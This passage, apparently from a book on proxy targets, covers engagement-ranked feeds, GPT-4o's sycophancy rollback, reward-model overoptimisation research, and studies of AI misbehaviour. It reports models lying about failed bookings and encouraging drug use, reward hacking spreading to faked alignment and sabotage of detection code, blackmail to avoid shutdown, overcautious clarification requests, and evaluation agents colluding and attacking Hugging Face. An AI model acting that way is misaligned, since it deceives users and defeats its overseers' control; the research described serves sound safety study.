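Facebook chose a different replacement. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's feed at the time, described the aim as more connection with people and less "consuming media in isolation" in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018).

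This is closer to a purpose than anything in a weighted sum, but the company still needed something it could calculate. Facebook already ranked posts by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. In an earlier post, Mosseri said the system would now also predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, and show those higher.

By the end of the month, Fortune reported that changes to the feed had reduced the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 5 per cent. Zuckerberg said he expected people to interact more over time and the time they did spend to become more valuable. The company was therefore willing to let its old target fall for something it cared about more, as YouTube had been when it gave up a fifth of its views. But neither less time spent nor more interaction would show that the remaining time was better. A long exchange of insults between two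 brothers-in-law under a post about immigration also counts as interaction between family members, and a system that predicts comments will be good at finding posts that start such arguments.

X has since taken a similar approach. In the 2026 code, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20 when the two people follow each other and the reply is to an original post. This favours friends over strangers but still doesn't distinguish a kind reply from a cruel one.

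### An assistant that agreed too much

Chatbots let companies ask about satisfaction more directly, since users can mark each answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing it. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what pleased them instead of what was true or useful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

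OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as being correct, helpful, safe and liked. For this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes in the update, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

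Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but a weighted sum can go wrong even when every part is reasonable, because adding a reward reduces the relative influence of the others. If three rewards count equally and a company adds a fourth of the same size, each of the first three falls from a third of the total to a quarter. A reward for honesty can lose influence this way without anyone intending it.

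The user ratings weren't necessarily the main cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It doesn't report results from training the same update without the ratings, a comparison researchers can make in training experiments.

OpenAI also made the mistake of relying on user satisfaction when it decided to release the update. It had given the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of other users, and those with the new version seemed to like it. The update also did well on automated tests, though none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the user data and test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

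Besides the proxy, OpenAI had a written statement of its aims, the Model Spec, which described how its models should behave and explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its testers knew the document well. The company still released the update, but the document probably helped it recognise the problem within days. A company with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to judge by would have seen only that the product was popular.

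OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over a problem with a model's behaviour even when user comparisons look good. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret an answer, as when a chatbot encourages a man to resign in a temper and he is out of work a month later. It will help less when they never find out that the answer was bad. A woman whose chatbot assures her that her weak novel is brilliant may still be delighted a year later, and blame publishers for rejecting it. Students' ratings of their professors had a similar weakness, since the students couldn't yet know how they would do in later courses.

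### The case for letting users decide

Attention and satisfaction became targets partly because the alternative, giving people what is good for them, requires someone to decide what that is. The people in a position to decide are mostly employees of a few companies who have never met the user. A night-shift worker who watches two hours of fishing videos at breakfast knows things about her life that no evaluator does. Her choices are some evidence of what suits her, and following them at least gives her some influence over what she sees.

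These targets have also had some benefits. Using watch time dealt with misleading titles, and star ratings can show regret that watch time doesn't measure. In Milli and colleagues' audit, people slightly preferred the engagement-based feed overall. Kleinberg and colleagues think it is as wrong to assume all online content is addictive as to ignore the possibility, and in their model a company that stopped serving chips altogether would usually be making a mistake.

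Expert judgement also needs evidence that it is reliable. OpenAI's testers were right about GPT-4o, but we know about their doubts because the release went badly. The company doesn't say how often testers have disliked a change that turned out well. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI conceded that no single default personality could suit them all. YouTube admits that there is often no clear consensus on what counts as misinformation, which is one reason it demotes such videos instead of removing them.

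Relying on users' choices still requires some judgement. Somebody at X decided that a reply should count ten times as much as a like. If the woman can't stop watching but later wishes she had, a company can go by her viewing time or by her survey answers, and claim either way to be following her preferences. Choosing between her preferences isn't neutral, though it is a more modest judgement than overruling them all, as YouTube does with the flat Earth.

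Companies could leave more of that choice to users. Twitter let people switch to a feed of recent tweets from the accounts they followed, and Narayanan notes that the heavy weight on "not interested" let them improve their feeds with a little effort. OpenAI said it would let people choose between several personalities for ChatGPT. These controls respect people more than guessing does and give a company evidence about what people want on reflection. But Milli and colleagues point out that companies rarely receive such signals, so for most users the company's default remains the target.

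The argument from users' choices is weakest when those choices harm somebody else. Suppose people in the theatre's town start posting again about the foreman and the mining disaster. They read every word, reply at length, give the posts five stars and say they want more. A service pursuing any of the targets in this section would put the posts at the top of the feed. The foreman's widow doesn't use the service, so the harm to her would not affect its score.

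## AI systems trained on proxies

Researchers can train the same model twice with different rewards, or train it on a proxy while holding back a better measure for comparison, whereas a company that changes its feed can't see what would have happened under another target. These experiments also help show whether a system wants its proxy, which clicks and star ratings can't settle. When training keeps whatever scores well on a proxy, it selects the system's behaviour by that proxy. The system may or may not also want the proxy, in the thin sense that it has learned to aim at the score and will look for new ways to raise it when the old ones stop working. Even Quinn's radio man wants something in this sense. A system that has only picked up habits that scored well may be harmless once those habits no longer apply, but a system that aims at the score will keep finding loopholes.

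### A model that stands in for the truth

It is hard to measure how far a proxy has drifted from people's opinions, because asking people to rate thousands of answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It had 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train much smaller reward models, the smallest with 3 million parameters. Then they optimised a language model's answers to score highly on a small model, and scored the results with the gold model.

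They optimised using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*. Best-of-n does not change the language model. It has the model write *n* answers to the same request, then selects the one with the highest proxy score.

To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the chosen answers become less like the ones the model would have given at first. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

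best-of-n: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25, and that we measure the gold score in standard deviations above its starting point. For best-of-n, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so we can work out what happens as the proxy chooses from more answers:

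| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score keeps rising down the table because the best answer in a bigger pool always scores at least as high. Once the pool exceeds about 150 answers, the true score falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, so the test could have shown the formula to be wrong.

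The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β would double the best attainable score. Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning α hardly depended on their size, so the improvement came from a smaller β. Collecting four times as many comparisons also helped, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

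Enlarging the language model itself from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely moved the peak. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour did not help either. The penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. In the traffic simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, by contrast, a well-chosen penalty turned a disastrous outcome into an improvement.

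Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't be the only cause of the drift, because the true score would then keep rising, as it does in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case. Something else must be going wrong at high scores, perhaps the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

Best-of-n is clear evidence that a proxy can do damage through selection alone. Nobody trains the language model to raise the score, so it can't learn a goal from it. The model produces the same distribution of answers as before, and the harm comes entirely from using the score to choose among them.

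### What later studies found

That early work used GPT-3 models, which are tiny by current standards, and a gold model that is only a copy of some people's preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, finds that the pattern has held up well, with overoptimisation remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The survey also notes that overoptimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

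Researchers are unsure whether more capable models overoptimise proxies more or less, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects conflicting results. Among models trained directly on preferences, one with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. In other work, more capable agents often got higher proxy scores and lower true scores by exploiting badly specified rewards. This may be because a larger model trained on preferences also learns those preferences more accurately, whereas a fixed, badly specified reward doesn't improve as the agent becomes more capable.

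*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that developers can't always afford a bigger reward model, since these usually start from large, expensive language models. It proposes training several reward models and using them together. An answer that exploits one model's mistake may still score poorly on the others, much as managers who saw two satisfaction scores disagree were reminded that neither was satisfaction itself. This helps less when all the models share the mistake.

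The clearest advance concerns data. Gao and colleagues could see that more comparisons helped but found no tidy formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons to train the reward model, and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, the gain in true score is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*).

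*M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and contain no information about the quality of any others. If quality is normally distributed, the best of *N* answers is on average no more than √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the mean. So there is a limit to how good an answer the data can help you find, however hard you optimise. Past that limit, optimisation can only exploit the proxy's extrapolations.

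Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. It implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the attainable gain by only about a quarter. Developers can also use it to decide when to stop, by letting *K* grow only in step with log *M*. However, the derivation assumes normally distributed quality, and the experiments used the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality. An organisation could therefore follow the rule perfectly and still end up with high-scoring answers that people don't like.

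### Training on a thumbs-up

Users' ratings are a worse proxy than a copy of a gold model, because the system can influence the people who give them. OpenAI used such ratings to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, but never showed how much they contributed to the update's sycophancy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of such ratings by training language models only on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

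The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and other language models played the users. In one kind of conversation, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they tended to give the assistant lower ratings if it admitted the failure. After training, the assistant claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another kind, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to drugs, and rated it highly for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model almost never showed them.

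Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants to be encouraged to use heroin, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. The background text for one group implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The text for the other group implied that they made their own decisions, and these users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible answers.

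This makes the harm hard to find. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible users. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and sometimes scored better. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the assistant sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

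The users in these experiments were language models following instructions, and the difference between the two groups was written into their descriptions. Real dependence is presumably harder to spot. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often this would happen with real people. It shows that a small group with bad ratings is enough to teach a model a second way of behaving, and that a good average rating can hide that behavior.

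There is strong evidence here that training selected for behavior that earned a thumbs-up, but only weak evidence that the model wanted one. The model seemed to choose its victims, which might suggest that it did, but a habit such as "encourage people who sound dependent" would produce the same conversations, and training would reinforce that habit whether or not the model had any idea that ratings existed. Williams and colleagues also let the models reason privately before answering. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but mostly the models produced justifications for whatever training had rewarded. A model that justifies one more drink as a way to help a recovering alcoholic relax is not obviously calculating how to get a better rating.

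### When the reward is right

A system can also learn a proxy when its reward is exactly what the designers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still skillfully avoiding the monsters.

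This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had led to the same behaviour and reward, so nothing in training could favour one over the other. Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often.

The coin reward selected the agent's behaviour, but the agent learned to pursue something else. We can't say exactly what, since aiming for the end wall and simply moving right would produce much the same behaviour, but it clearly wasn't the reward. This suggests that a theatre's system trained on seat counts might not pursue seat counts, and might favour tribute bands instead. Even if the theatre switched to a perfect measure of quality, the system could learn to favour long plays if every good play in the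 training data happened to be long.

### From cheating to sabotage

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a training or test signal in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, a programming agent might make its work appear to pass a test without solving the problem. Developers might hope that a model that does this will otherwise behave well.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They took a model that had not yet had safety training and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, in some cases by training it on documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating.

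The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that its training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had malicious plans, and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent with access to tools.

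The researchers had given the model knowledge of the cheats and chosen tasks where the cheats would work, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary training would have the same result. But the kind of behaviour that spread is evidence of what the model learned. A model that had learned only to seek high scores would have no reason to help a stranger with a malicious plan, since helping didn't raise its score. This model behaved more as if it had learned from cheating what sort of character it was. In human writing, people who secretly cheat are more likely than others to lie and to betray an employer, and a model trained on that writing may have picked up the connection.

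### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

If that explanation is right, the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour should depend on how the model interprets the cheating, and researchers could change that interpretation without changing the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by adding a statement to the training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat at almost every opportunity, but its other misbehaviour was 75 to 90 per cent lower than that of a model that had learned to cheat without permission.

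The technique, called inoculation prompting, separates selection by a proxy from what a model learns as a result, which usually go together. Both models had the same reward and exploited it in much the same way, so selection by the proxy was nearly identical, but they learned very different things. Similarly, an amateur actor who cheats at cards in a play makes the same moves as a man who cheats for money, but doesn't become a cheat by doing so.

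*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) sketches another, more mechanical explanation, in which training increases a bad behaviour only as much as is needed to earn the reward. Suppose a system cheats 5 per cent of the time by default and training raises this to 100 per cent, an increase of 95 points. If an instruction to cheat already raises the rate to 80 per cent before training, training adds only 20 points. Even if all of that increase remains when the instruction is removed, the system will cheat about 25 per cent of the time. Consistent with this, the paper found that instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training left less of it afterwards.

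On this account, the instruction reduces the pressure that training puts on the model to change, which could happen even if the model understood nothing about permission. The two explanations could both be true, and we can't tell from the results so far how much each contributes.

The protection is also partial. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), trained models to write insecure code while instructing them to be malicious. When tested without that instruction, the models very rarely misbehaved in other ways. But telling them they were evil easily brought the misbehaviour back, and telling them they wrote insecure code did so to some degree. Even telling them they wrote *secure* code had an effect. The models had learned the bad behaviour and tied it to certain cues, which a user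 might supply by accident.

Giving a model permission to exploit a target also doesn't tell it the target's purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues didn't tell the model what the programming tests were for, and it kept defeating their purpose. If a theatre told its system "we know that paying people to sit in the seats is silly, but do it anyway", that might prevent the system from becoming dishonest in other ways, but the hall would still be full of people who were not watching the play.

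### Training on reasons

Anthropic has also tried giving its models reasons. In January 2026 it replaced a list of principles for Claude with a longer document, often called its constitution, that explains why it wants Claude to act in certain ways. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles in new situations, which they can't do by mechanically following specific rules. That claim is a hypothesis about how models learn, and the company's researchers later published experiments relevant to it.

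*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses fictional scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In one, the agent is assigned the goal of serving American interests, and it learns from company emails that Kyle, an executive who is about to shut it down, is having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail him often argued that they could not serve the goal if they were shut down. They reasoned quite competently from the goal, but they had no account of what it was for or what should limit it.

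Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time across three such tests. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI system did the right thing, and were surprised that the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples in which the AI system also did the right thing but more often discussed its values and explained its choice. Training on the best set of these reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

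That is a large difference between two sets of examples that show the same good behaviour. However, the researchers got the better examples by instructing a model to be open, to respect rules and to leave final decisions to people, which may have improved other parts of the examples as well as the explanations. The comparison is also only between examples with and without reasons, so it doesn't test reasons against a bare list of rules, the approach Anthropic said it was moving away from.

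A further experiment strengthens the case for reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model wasn't acting as an agent in these conversations and had no opportunity for blackmail, yet this training improved its behaviour on the tests as much as the scenarios did, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. When the researchers omitted that step, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

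In its reasoning about Kyle after this training, the model instead noted that the company's leaders had approved the shutdown and were entitled to change their priorities, and that a good goal doesn't justify every means of achieving it. This is close to Grietzer's idea that how an agent pursues something matters as well as how much of it results. We can't tell from such a passage whether the model has grasped the point or has learned to write as if it had. But its behaviour also improved in situations unlike those in its training, as we would expect if it had learned something general.

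The experiments also produced a proxy failure. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the tests, but not on a broader automated assessment. The training had mostly made the tests less useful, as the prizes in Kenya did to the exams that counted towards them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in less familiar situations.

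Google DeepMind informally reported related effects from training Gemini 3 Flash to have certain good traits. The work built on a finding by Li and colleagues that teaching a model the reasons for a behaviour can help it to generalise. Training on conversations that displayed the traits improved the model's behaviour on all four safety tests, and training on documents about the traits improved it on most of them. The most successful description of the traits also explained how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them, but the researchers didn't test how much that explanation contributed.

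Developers wanted a model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they gave it many reasonable examples of doing so. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when somebody asked it what 1 + 1 was. It had seen too few examples of when not to ask, so the examples had become a misleading proxy for good judgement. When asked, some models could also list the traits their developers wanted, but they didn't show those traits in conversation.

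Reasons may not be the only way to get good behaviour to spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered and when people pressed the models to misbehave. A model's expectations about how AI systems behave may matter too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* sets out the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because they have read so many stories about AI systems that do. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this. Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude, and training on stories about admirable AI systems improved its behaviour.

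Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in training that encourages it. The reasons improved how models behaved when they had a tempting goal and an opportunity to misuse it. If training then continues to reward cheating, it contradicts what the model was told, and these experiments don't show which would affect its behavior more.

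### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a particular weakness. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents seemed motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation was scored, and less by wanting to steal the answers.

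This is much better evidence of wanting than anything in the experiments with simulated users. A habit that had once earned a good score wouldn't explain why hundreds of agents spent days investigating a scorer they had never seen. They even tried to get round a check that OpenAI hadn't switched on, so they were responding to their own beliefs about the scorer. Their reasoning might have been a rationalisation, as it often was in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but here it matched what they did.

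METR found that agents joined the attack partly out of a general inclination to help their peers, so the pursuit of a high score does not fully explain their behavior. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results in order to gather information for the others, a risk that an agent pursuing only its own score would have left to another agent.

This incident proves that current agents can investigate how a test is scored and harm outsiders in the process, but it doesn't show how common that is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied only those that used the message board. The investigators had six days and relied on AI systems, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. Their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. To find that out, somebody would have to train a similar model without rewards that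 it could get by cheating, give it the same impossible tasks, and see whether it still looked for the scorer.
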